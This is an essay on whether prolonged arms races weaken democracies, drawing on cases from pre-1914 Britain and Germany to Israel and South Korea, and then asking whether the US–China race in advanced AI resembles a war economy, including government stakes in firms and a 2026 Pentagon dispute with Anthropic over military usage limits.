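L = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × C + 0.5 × E^1.585 × C

L is the liberal democracy index. E is a score for electoral democracy, which includes freedom of speech and association. C is a score for individual liberties, equality before the law, and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the executive. A large rise in one score can outweigh a fall in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that E rises from 0.70 to 0.85 because a country stops rigging elections in one region, while C falls from 0.85 to 0.80 because its legislature loses control of the intelligence agencies. L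 still rises, from about 0.60 to 0.70.

Something like this may have happened in the United States. Much of the rise in the index coincides with the end of legal segregation and the return of Black voters to southern politics. That was an enormous gain, but it did nothing for a dismissed engineer or for someone whose letters the CIA was opening. The index also measures change over time, not the effect of the arms race. If the civil rights movement would have succeeded anyway, the score might have risen sooner or higher without the arms race. V-Dem has no question about who can start a nuclear war, so Congress's loss of control over that decision hardly affects the American score.

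## Other countries in long arms races

The United States entered the Cold War with a constitution more than 150 years old, two established parties and courts that were used to ruling against presidents. Its experience therefore can't show whether long arms races are fairly safe for all democracies or only for well-established ones. Comparing two rivals in the same race helps. If the race decides the outcome, they should change in similar ways, but if earlier institutions decide it, they should stay about as different as they were at the start.

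### Britain and Germany before 1914

In 1898 and 1900 the German parliament passed laws that committed the country to a large battle fleet. Britain, which depended on its navy, built more ships in response. In early 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was building faster than it admitted. The cabinet had been arguing over whether to order four new battleships or six, and it ordered eight. Germany turned out not to have the extra ships, just as the Soviet Union turned out not to have the missile lead that Americans feared in 1960.

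David Lloyd George, the finance minister, needed about £16 million for the battleships and old-age pensions. His budget of April 1909 raised taxes on large incomes and inheritances and added new taxes on land. The House of Lords, most of whose members had inherited their seats, rejected it by 350 votes to 75. The Liberal government fought two elections in 1910 and stayed in power after both with the support of Irish and Labour members. The Parliament Act of August 1911 then took away the Lords' power to block money bills and limited them to delaying most other bills for about two years. It also cut the maximum time between elections from seven years to five.

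Here the need for money strengthened elected politicians against hereditary ones, as the bargaining theory predicts. But the Liberals had wanted to curb the Lords for years, and they would have needed money for pensions even without the battleships.

The race also damaged British liberties. On 18 August 1911, the day the Parliament Act became law, the House of Commons passed the Official Secrets Bill in less than an hour. Ministers presented it as a measure against German spies, but its second section made it a crime for officials to reveal almost any official information, however harmless, without permission. Parliament did not replace that section until 1989. The government had also founded a secret service in 1909. MI5 grew out of it and had no basis in law for 80 years.

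In Germany all men over 25 could vote for the Reichstag, which had to approve taxes and budgets. But the emperor chose the chancellor, whom the Reichstag could not remove. The navy laws fixed the number of ships and the age at which the navy would replace them, partly to make it hard for later Reichstag members to refuse the money. In 1909 conservatives helped defeat an inheritance tax that would have paid for some of the arms, and the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, resigned. The emperor, who had already lost confidence in him, picked his successor.

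Four years later, army officers at Zabern in Alsace unlawfully arrested civilians after local protests against the garrison. The Reichstag censured the new chancellor by 293 votes to 54, but he stayed in office. Parliament did not control the German executive before the race and still did not in 1914, so the race did little to make the government more accountable. It also did not make German politics much less free, since the Socialists became the largest party in the Reichstag in 1912.

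Earlier institutions therefore explain much of the difference between Germany and Britain, but geography matters too. Germany had land frontiers with France and Russia and kept a large conscript army, while Britain was protected by the Channel and had no conscription until 1916. Germany's regime may also have influenced the arms race. The historian Volker Berghahn has argued that German leaders wanted the fleet partly to rally voters round the monarchy and weaken the Socialists.

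### India and Pakistan

When India and Pakistan became independent in August 1947, they divided British India's army and civil service between them. They have since fought four wars, and both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Indian voters have repeatedly replaced their governments, but Pakistan's generals seized power in 1958, 1977 and 1999 and ruled for more than 30 years in all. No Pakistani prime minister has completed a five-year term.

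Pakistan carried the heavier burden of the two countries. It was much smaller, and in its early years it spent more than half of the central government's budget on defence. It was also the one that lost its democracy, as the first two links in the chain would suggest.

But Pakistan also began with weaker civilian institutions than India. India had a constitution by 1950 and held its first general election in 1951–52, under a Congress party with branches across most of the country. Pakistan adopted its first constitution only in 1956 and held its first direct national election in 1970. The first coup came in peacetime, a few months before a planned election. In *Army and Nation* (2015), the political scientist Steven Wilkinson adds that Pakistan inherited an army drawn largely from one province, Punjab, while Indian leaders took steps to keep their generals weak. The rivalry gave Pakistan's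 army money and prestige, which it was able to turn into political power because the country's parties were weak.

Democracy and civil liberties suffered in India. It declared an emergency during a month-long war with China in 1962 and kept it in force until January 1968. Another, declared during the 1971 war with Pakistan, lasted until 1977. The worst abuses came under a third emergency, which Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared in June 1975 after a court annulled her election to parliament. Her government censored the press and jailed more than 100,000 people without trial. She was trying to save her position, and Pakistan had little to do with it. In 1977 she called an election and lost.

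In Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, the rivalry has had a more direct effect. Since 1990, Indian soldiers there have had wide powers to shoot and arrest people, and nobody can prosecute them for using those powers unless the central government gives permission.

### America's allies

Britain, Australia and the United States were Cold War allies with long-established elections and courts, but they dealt with domestic communism very differently.

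In March 1948 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, announced that the government would remove communists and fascists from work vital to the security of the state. The government did not try to test the loyalty of every civil servant. By the mid-1950s it had removed fewer than 200 people and moved many of them to other posts. Britain had at least as much reason as the United States to fear spies, since Klaus Fuchs was working at a British atomic laboratory when he was found to be a Soviet spy.

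The Australian government tried to ban the Communist Party, but the High Court struck down the law in March 1951. The prime minister, Robert Menzies, then asked voters for the power to ban the party, and they narrowly refused that September, while Australian troops were fighting in Korea. West Germany, a new democracy with Soviet forces on its border, banned its Communist Party in 1956.

These countries faced the same rival, so the race cannot explain why mass loyalty testing went so much further in the United States. Domestic politics is the more likely cause, because no British party had a comparable chance to win power by accusing its opponents of sheltering communists.

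In nuclear policy, Britain's experience was much closer to America's. A committee of six ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb, without telling the full cabinet. Attlee's government hid about £100 million of the cost from parliament. In the 1970s governments of both parties spent around £1 billion on Chevaline, an improved warhead system that parliament did not learn about until 1980. Britain and the United States have very different constitutions, but both let a few people make the main nuclear decisions in secret, so this loss of democratic control probably has more to do with the weapons than with either country's institutions.

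### Japan's dispute over supreme command

Japan's 1889 constitution placed the army and navy under the emperor's command. The chiefs of staff could advise him without going through the cabinet. This mattered less in the 1920s, when party leaders usually headed the government and Japan accepted international limits on its battleships.

At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan, Britain and the United States agreed to limit smaller warships as well. The Japanese naval staff wanted 70 per cent of American strength, both overall and in heavy cruisers. The agreement gave Japan almost that much overall but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister, accepted it over the objections of the naval chief of staff. Opponents said he had usurped the emperor's right of supreme command. They included leaders of the opposition party, the Seiyukai, who wanted to bring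 down the cabinet.

Hamaguchi had a large majority in parliament, and the treaty came into force. But in November 1930 a nationalist shot him at Tokyo station, and he died the next year. In September 1931 army officers began the conquest of Manchuria without the government's approval. In May 1932 naval officers murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, who as leader of the Seiyukai had attacked Hamaguchi over the treaty. No other party leader headed a government until after the Second World War.

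From 1936 Japan's army and navy ministers again had to be serving officers, so either service could bring down a cabinet by refusing to supply one. Elections continued, and parliament kept what Lasswell called authority, but it had lost what he called control. In 1937 voters gave a large majority to parties critical of the military-backed cabinet. The cabinet resigned, but an aristocrat close to the court formed the next one, and Japan was soon at war in China.

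The arms race was only one cause of this crisis, which began when a government tried to limit the race. The army, which the treaty did not cover, did more damage than the navy, and the Depression had discredited the parties. But the naval rivalry gave officers a popular grievance and a constitutional argument that they could use against any civilian who tried to restrain them. In Britain or the United States, an admiral might have lost his job over a similar dispute.

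### Democracy under continuing threat

South Korea passed its National Security Act in December 1948, before the Korean War. Governments used it for decades against people they accused of sympathy with the communist North, including democrats who had none. General Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in 1961. In July 1972 the two Koreas announced their first joint principles for reunification. Three months later Park declared martial law and gave himself almost unlimited power, saying that the talks required national unity. He had earlier used the danger of war to justify strict rule, so it seems unlikely that the level of threat determined how harshly he governed.

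Mass protests in June 1987 forced South Korea's military government to accept a direct presidential election. That November, North Korean agents blew up a South Korean airliner, killing 115 people, but the election went ahead the next month. In 1997 voters elected as president Kim Dae-jung, whom a military court had once sentenced to death. South Korea has remained a democracy as North Korea has built nuclear weapons.

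Taiwan's government imposed martial law in May 1949, as it was losing the Chinese civil war, and kept it until 1987. Military courts tried tens of thousands of people. Legislators elected on the mainland in the late 1940s kept their seats until 1991, because the government said it could not hold new elections in provinces under communist control. Taiwan held full legislative elections in 1992. China fired missiles into nearby waters before the first direct presidential election in 1996, but Taiwanese voters elected the candidate Beijing most disliked.

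These cases count against the fourth link, but less strongly than they first seem to. Taiwan's reforms came after China had stopped shelling the offshore islands in 1979 and begun to talk of peaceful reunification. Both countries had also become much richer, and their dependence on American protection gave Washington influence over their rulers. Neither was a working democracy worn down by an arms race. At most, the confrontation helped their rulers delay democracy for about 40 years.

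South Korea still has the National Security Act, which makes it a crime to praise the North. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk-yeol, who was in political trouble, declared martial law, citing the danger from North Korea and its supposed sympathisers at home. This old argument persuaded few people. Within hours legislators pushed past soldiers into the National Assembly and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon gave way. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

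Greece followed a similar path. Its officers seized power in 1967, claiming to prevent a communist takeover, and their regime collapsed in 1974 after it provoked a Turkish invasion of Cyprus. Greece then spent more heavily on defence than most NATO members, mainly because of Turkey, while building a stable democracy.

### Israel

Israel has come closer than any other democracy to permanent mobilisation. It conscripts most Jewish men and women and calls them up as reservists for years afterwards. Defence took about 30 per cent of its output in 1975, more than twice the American peak during the Korean War. It has nevertheless held competitive elections since 1949. Public anger over the 1973 war helped drive Prime Minister Golda Meir from office in 1974, and in 1977 voters ended almost three decades of Labour rule. The Supreme Court hears cases against the security forces and has sometimes ruled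 against them. In 1999 it banned several brutal methods of interrogation.

Israel has mobilised very heavily, but its citizens have kept most of the checks that the garrison state theory says such mobilisation should destroy. Some restrictions have lasted, including the state of emergency declared in 1948 and a military censor's power to stop the press from publishing secrets.

Others have faced far greater restrictions. Until 1966 Israel governed most of its Arab citizens through the army. They could vote, but many needed a permit to leave their home area. In June 1967 Israel captured the West Bank and Gaza. Palestinians in the West Bank have since lived under military law and military courts, while Israeli settlers there live largely under Israeli law and vote in Israeli elections.

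Military rule over the Palestinians results mainly from conquest and a dispute over land, and an arms race alone would not have produced it. But the case shows that asking whether a country stayed democratic can miss this kind of rule. V-Dem scores Israel and the Palestinian territories separately, so Israel's score leaves out most of the people who live under its army and have no vote.

### Larger samples

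Selected cases can support almost any theory, so political scientists have also looked for patterns across many countries. Gibler argues in *The Territorial Peace* (2012) that the most dangerous threat to democracy is a neighbour that might take some of the country's land. Citizens care intensely about losing territory, so leaders have to respond. Defending it takes a large standing army, which a government can also use against its own people. Opposition politicians rally behind the leader, and Gibler thinks this gives leaders a good opportunity to permanently increase executive power.

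*Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, by Karreth, Tir and Gibler, estimates the latent threat to the territory of every democracy with contiguous neighbours between 1946 and 2016. Latent threat is danger that exists whether or not fighting breaks out. Democracies under high threat failed at higher rates, even after the researchers allowed for other common causes of failure. This is the best statistical evidence that a hostile environment can destroy a democracy. The study concerns threats across land borders, so it applies less directly to the United States, which the Soviet Union threatened with missiles rather than invasion by land.

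An older study suggests otherwise. Democracies rarely fight each other, and one possible explanation is that countries become autocratic while preparing for war, so that at least one side is no longer a democracy when the war starts. To test this, Mousseau and Shi (1999), in *A Test for Reverse Causality in the Democratic Peace Relationship*, looked at political institutions in the years before wars from 1816 to 1992.

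They began with 261 cases of a country taking part in a war. They kept those in which it fought a neighbour or a major power and lost at least 1,000 people in battle, because leaders have most reason to concentrate power when survival is at stake. They dropped countries less than ten years old and ones with missing data, and merged wars that overlapped or followed closely on one another. This left 113 cases. For each one they followed a democracy score, from −10 to +10, for up to 20 years before and after the war, and fitted this equation:

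D = a + b₁ × Level + b₂ × Shock + b₃ × Control + b₄ × Time

D is the democracy score. Level changes from 0 to 1 at a chosen date before the war and stays there, so it measures a lasting change. Shock also changes to 1 at that date but returns to 0 when the war ends, so it measures a temporary change. Control accounts for changes after the fighting starts, and Time removes any long-term trend. A prewar turn towards autocracy should make b₁ or b₂ negative, and their sum negative too. Because nobody knows exactly when leaders begin preparing for a war, Mousseau and Shi tried dates one, three and five years before each war.

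| Regime before the war | Cases | Declines, 1 year | Declines, 3 years | Declines, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 31 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mixed | 60 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Democracy | 22 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 113 | 9 | 10 | 12 |

The table includes only statistically significant declines. These declines were rare, and about as many countries became more democratic before a war as became less democratic. Among the democracies, the average fall was never more than half a point on the 21-point scale. Only one democracy, Turkey before its 1974 war in Cyprus, appeared to drop out of the democratic range.

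Even that case probably has little to do with war. With the three-year window, the measured change begins in 1971, when Turkey's generals forced out the elected government over unrest at home. The other two largest declines have similar explanations. France's decline before the Crimean War starts in the year of Louis-Napoleon's coup, and Egypt's before the 1956 war starts in 1953, when the officers who had overthrown the king banned political parties. The remaining declines are all small.

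The study is much weaker evidence that arms races are harmless. Mousseau and Shi measured broad institutions and deliberately left out civil liberties. Their data show no fall in democracy in Britain when it postponed elections during the Second World War, or in the United States when it interned citizens of Japanese descent. They also show no change in the United States before the Korean War, despite Truman's loyalty programme and the conviction of the Communist Party's leaders in those years. Mousseau and Shi tested for a sudden change shortly before a war, so they would miss a slow loss over 40 years, and they excluded every arms race that ended without a war.

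Dan Reiter's *Does Peace Nurture Democracy?* (2001) examined changes of regime between 1960 and 1992. He found only limited evidence that war prevents countries from becoming democratic, too little to explain why democracies seldom fight each other. In *The Reciprocal Relationship Between Military Conflict and Democracy* (2013), Kim and Rousseau studied international disputes from 1960 to 1988, using a model that simultaneously estimates the effects of democracy and conflict on each other. They found strong evidence that each makes the other less likely.

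The results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. A territorial threat that lasts for decades resembles an arms race more than the last few years before a war do, so the findings of Karreth and colleagues deserve more weight here. Even so, threat is an imperfect measure of arming, because a country may face great danger and arm very little, or arm heavily with little reason.

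### Reverse causation and selection

Autocracies tend to devote more of their resources to the military than democracies do, as Benjamin Fordham and Thomas Walker found in a 2005 study covering almost two centuries. But this does not show that military spending makes countries autocratic. Autocrats may spend more because they need soldiers to stay in power, and voters may prefer to spend money on something else.

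Countries also do not enter arms races at random. *The Democratic Peace and Rivalries* reports only one enduring rivalry between two consistently democratic states, so almost every long rivalry includes at least one country that was undemocratic for at least part of that time. A sample of countries in arms races will therefore contain many autocracies, even if arms races do not weaken democracy.

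Peace and democracy may also have common causes. Chiba and Gartzke (2021) set out to address this problem in *Make Two Democracies and Call Me in the Morning*. Wealth is a likely common cause, since it makes a country more likely to stay democratic and an arms race easier to afford. It may partly explain why American democracy survived the Cold War.

Selection bias can also hide the damage that arms races do to democracy. If democracies under severe threat collapse early or never form, those that remain will be unusually strong, and their survival will make the threat look less dangerous than it is. Israel is a poor guide to how an average democracy would fare if it spent 30 per cent of its output on arms.

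### Where erosion is most likely

Ronald Krebs, in *In the Shadow of War*, suggests separating the phases of a conflict and the institutions each one affects. A crisis tends to strengthen the executive, but mobilisation can weaken it because the government has to bargain for taxes and soldiers. Fighting puts pressure on dissent, and when peace comes, people can demand that the government give its powers back.

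Arms races don't fit this scheme well, because they prolong the first phase and may never reach the last. Looking at each institution separately also helps, because a country can keep free elections while its legislature loses control of security policy. *External Threat and Democratic Institutions* found a similar pattern.

The most serious warning sign in these cases is an army or executive that was already outside elected control. Japanese officers could block a civilian cabinet without overthrowing the constitution, because it gave them their own access to the emperor. Weak political parties are nearly as dangerous, since there may be nobody able to organise resistance or govern when the soldiers leave power. Both problems existed before the arms race began, so a government could in principle correct them early.

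The type of threat also matters. As Hamilton argued, a neighbour that can invade endangers liberty more than a distant rival does, and the smaller of two rivals is under greater strain. Rulers gain most from the threat when they can plausibly link their domestic opponents to the enemy, as they could in divided Korea and in China's unfinished civil war. Losses of liberty also last longer when they fall on people who cannot vote the government out, as the difference between Israeli citizens and Palestinians shows.

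Strong courts and parties protect less against secrecy than against military rule or mass purges. Britain had neither of those, and its voters regularly removed governments throughout the Cold War, but its parliament did not know that it was paying for a nuclear bomb.

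## Whether a race in advanced AI needs a war economy

Private companies are paying for most of the race to build advanced AI, whereas governments paid for nearly all of the battleships, bombers and missiles in earlier arms races. Four American firms plan to spend more than $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it on data centres and the chips inside them, and the federal government contributes very little. So far, AI does not fit the first step in the argument, that a long arms race forces the state to take resources on an unusual scale.

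### How far there is a race between states

People usually see the prize as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as the most capable people. Superintelligence, which would far outperform people at nearly all such work, might follow soon after.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the idea had not yet had much influence on American military or industrial policy, and that most policymakers wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* lists a national goal for quantum computing and tighter control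 of chip exports among the commission's priorities for 2025, but no AGI programme. However, the commission put one recommendation about advanced technology, including AI, in a classified annex.

Official language has since become more competitive. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, citing competition with China, and said "Whoever wins AI wins", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

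It is much less clear that China is in the same race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, do not see the secrecy or the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China's public statements and behaviour do not obviously suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China wants to get there first. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which, like the Air Force during the missile gap, know more than outsiders and stand to gain from the policies they recommend.

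The commission's research partly supports these doubts. Habertürk's *Çin açık kaynak yapay zekada ABD’yi geride bırakıyor!* summarises a March 2026 report by the commission, which emphasises China's freely available models and its use of AI in factories, logistics and robots. The commission's job is to look for threats from China, so it has little reason to play down a Chinese race to superintelligence. But its 2026 annual report found that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. China's public restraint is also weak evidence against such a race, since a government that had started a secret AGI project would not announce it.

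American policy has been inconsistent. The government has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which fits poorly with a race for military supremacy. But it has also issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

Companies are racing to build advanced AI, and the United States and China have a broader technological and military rivalry. A race between the two governments to build superintelligence is so far mainly something Americans expect. Rendall and colleagues warn that this expectation could bring about such a race if China concludes it has to compete.

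### The spending compared with the Cold War

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up four companies' forecasts of their capital spending for 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. American GDP is about $32 trillion, so the midpoint of $730 billion is 2.3 per cent of GDP. A GDP figure a trillion dollars higher or lower would change that share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

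Total federal spending on AI is harder to establish, because military and intelligence agencies spread it across many programmes and classify some of it. One visible part is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department-led programme to use AI in science. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

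| Spending | Share of US GDP, % |
|---|---|
| Agencies' commitments to the Genesis Mission, if spent in one year | 0.02 |
| Manhattan Project, most expensive year | about 0.4 |
| Defence, fiscal 1940 | 1.7 |
| Four technology companies' capital spending, 2026 | 2.3 |
| Defence, fiscal 1979 | 4.5 |
| Defence, fiscal 1953 | 13.8 |

As a share of GDP, the four companies' spending is about half of defence spending at its Cold War low in 1979, and a sixth of defence spending at the peak of the Korean War. Even if federal spending on AI were ten times the Genesis commitments, it would equal about 7 per cent of what the four companies plan to spend.

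The comparison is rough. The companies' total includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres in other countries, but leaves out other firms that are building data centres. Defence budgets also pay for wages and fuel, while the companies' capital spending excludes the cost of running data centres.

The bigger problem is that the two kinds of spending place very different demands on the public. Taxpayers had to pay for missiles, but shareholders and lenders choose whether to fund data centres and bear the loss if the investment fails. They can also change their minds. Alphabet, Google's owner, lost more than 12 per cent of its market value on the first trading day after its third-quarter results, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

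Most of this spending also has a commercial purpose. In April 2026 Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reported that Google's cloud business had sold $20 billion of services in a quarter and had contracts for more than $460 billion of future work. The companies would probably have built many of these data centres even if China had no AI industry, so it would be wrong to count the whole 2.3 per cent as the cost of a race between states.

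Private funding does reduce democratic control. Congress voted on the defence budget every year of the Cold War, but it does not vote on how fast Google or Microsoft should build advanced AI. Their spending could therefore have military consequences even though voters were never asked to approve it.

Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons let him cut the defence budget, whereas AI is also getting more expensive. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies' capital spending was 84 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that spending by the largest data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, or about 3.5 per cent of GDP.

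### What the government already provides

The federal government has made it easier for companies to build data centres and power plants. The Trump administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers, whereas governments usually add regulations when they mobilise for war. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for such private projects. Three of them, at Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, had produced material for nuclear weapons.

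The government has occasionally compelled companies to supply electricity. Since May 2025 the Energy Department has issued emergency orders to keep running several old power plants that their owners had planned to close. It cited the risk of shortages, and data centres are one reason demand is growing.

States can also slow the construction of data centres. In 2026 Texas paused approvals for data centres to connect to its electricity grid, and a 2025 state law lets the grid operator cut power to the largest new users in an emergency. The law gives households priority over data centres, whereas in a war economy the government would supply the military's factories first and make households wait.

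The Genesis Mission resembles the Manhattan Project more in its publicity than in its work, which is not a race to AGI. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the mission's first year, and UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science* puts their cost at $434 million. The four technology companies spend that much in a little over five hours. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*, the largest grants funded research on subjects such as fusion energy, rare-earth elements, particle accelerators and enzymes.

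Companies have promised the Genesis Mission another $2.5 billion, including computing time and access to their models. So the private sector is subsidising a government AI programme, whereas during the Cold War the government paid for most of defence contractors' research.

Congress has also limited the Genesis Mission. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A draft Senate bill would allow about $468 million for work on the mission. Its director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that a lack of money was holding it back. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputes claims that his office has diverted money from other research. If those claims are true, the mission is taking resources from other science, as military projects often did, though on a small scale.

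### The government as shareholder

The government has gone furthest beyond its usual peacetime role by buying shares in companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals since January 2025 that gave the government shares or the right to acquire them. The deals cost about $30 billion in all, and 14 involved chips. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* uses a count from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, which counts companies rather than deals.

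The largest chip deal gave the government 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board. The administration paid for much of the stake with money that Congress had approved in 2022 as grants to help companies build chip factories in the United States.

Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, told CBS News that the administration had built up these holdings without legislation. He compared this to a referee acquiring a stake in the teams. Earlier American governments bought shares in companies too, but usually in a war or financial crisis and with the approval of Congress. The sums are too small to amount to a war economy. But officials have used the kind of discretion expected under the second link, even though private investors were already paying for most of the race.

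Government stakes in the frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, have only been discussed. OpenAI talked to the government about a 5 per cent stake, but Anthropic had held no such talks by July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). When Time asked Trump whether he would buy a stake in either firm, he said "I might". In November he said he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but was worried about the legal problems.

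### How investment could become mobilisation

Private funding could collapse. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Bank of America forecasts that the large data-centre companies will spend about $163 billion more than they take in during 2027. If lenders lost confidence, the government would have to decide whether to let construction shrink or pay for it. Replacing all of the companies' forecast 2027 spending would cost more than the fiscal 2025 defence budget of roughly $890 billion.

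A government would probably pay for much less than that. If investors withdrew because AI had proved less useful than they hoped, the military case for continuing would be weaker too. A state rescue is more likely if officials still believe the technology is decisive but companies cannot earn enough from it. A rescue can keep the legislature involved, as it did in the financial crisis of 2008, when Congress authorised the government to buy stakes in hundreds of banks.

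A shortage of chips or power would put more pressure on the government to tell companies what to do, because money alone could not solve it quickly. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so a blockade or war there would cut off much of the supply. Officials might then decide which companies, laboratories and military programmes got the remaining chips. Minor delays are already occurring. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late.

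Governments are much less likely to force people to serve. A frontier AI company needs far fewer skilled researchers and engineers than an army needs soldiers. Nothing about the race so far suggests a need for conscription, which was the heaviest burden the Cold War placed on ordinary Americans.

The government could also take over the most advanced work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that it might do this without nationalising any company, by claiming so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model. Whether the law would allow this is uncertain.

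### The case for a single state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give whoever had it first a decisive military advantage, so the United States had to win the race to build it. He added that a large lead would let the country slow down near the end to make the technology safe.

Security is another reason for a state project. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether there should be one, cites a RAND report that found companies may not be able to protect their models from determined foreign governments without state help. A single project would also end the race between American companies, each of which has a reason to neglect safety if its rivals do.

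Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare an American state project with three other paths. They rate each path's risk of people losing control of AI, criminals or terrorists misusing it, great powers going to war, and a harmful regime becoming permanent. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction.

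| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American state project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are their own judgments, and people who are less worried about losing control would rate the paths differently. They think a state project would lead to less misuse than private development but a higher risk of war and of a permanent bad regime. They favour the international halt, though they admit it would be difficult to carry out.

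### The case against it

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, its rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it first. They think a country could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations:

1. Its rivals do not understand how important superintelligence is.
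2. It keeps the project secret, which is probably impossible at the scale required.
3. Its rivals believe they can win, in which case its own victory is uncertain.

They also describe the choice as a "trust dilemma", in which both countries prefer mutual restraint and each races only because it expects the other to. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, an agreement could work if each country could check that the other was keeping it.

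This argument is strongest against people who expect AI to give one country a sudden, decisive advantage. If AI improves military power gradually, rivals have time to catch up and less reason to attack, but a Manhattan Project is also less necessary. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, but they think one might if the other's AI were visibly improving very fast.

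Katzke and Futerman are less convincing on verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But American companies now use the same kinds of chips and data centres to serve customers and to train their most advanced models, so inspectors might struggle to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI.

They also argue that whoever controlled the finished system would have too much power for a democracy to check. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes some protection against reckless decisions during development. Congress would create a board of technical experts that could stop the training of new models, and staff would have protected ways to object.

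Even a state project might not need a war economy. If it took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, it would cost about $130 billion a year, roughly 15 per cent of the fiscal 2025 defence budget. Congress could pay for that through ordinary taxes or borrowing. The project might need much more, since nobody knows what it would take to build superintelligence. But it would compete with AI companies for chips, electricity and researchers from the start, so the government would probably be tempted to requisition computing power long before it needed wartime taxes.

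## Government control, secrecy and staff vetting at AI companies

The US government has already threatened to compel an AI company to work on its terms. In February 2026 it wanted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to drop two limits on how the military could use them. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. In June the Commerce Department used its power over exports to take two Anthropic models offline. Because neither step needed wartime taxes or conscription, they are better tests of the second and third links in the chain, which are how much discretion officials gain and whether anyone can check how they use it.

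### The dispute over surveillance and weapons

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might choose a target and fire on it without a human decision, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

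In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace these limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fire weapons by itself, and that existing surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. The second argument has merit because American agencies can buy people's location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant. AI makes it much easier to combine such records into a file on each person, so "lawful" uses include many that Congress has never considered.

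The government also had a serious argument. Commanders answer to an elected president, and Congress can change the law on weapons or surveillance, but nobody elected Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of essential military software controlling its lawful uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. No army could fight comfortably under that arrangement. Eisenhower's second warning, that public policy could become the captive of a technological elite, applies here at least as well as his first.

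This is a good argument for buying from another company. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could do so and offered to help it switch. The lawsuits were about what the government did beyond that.

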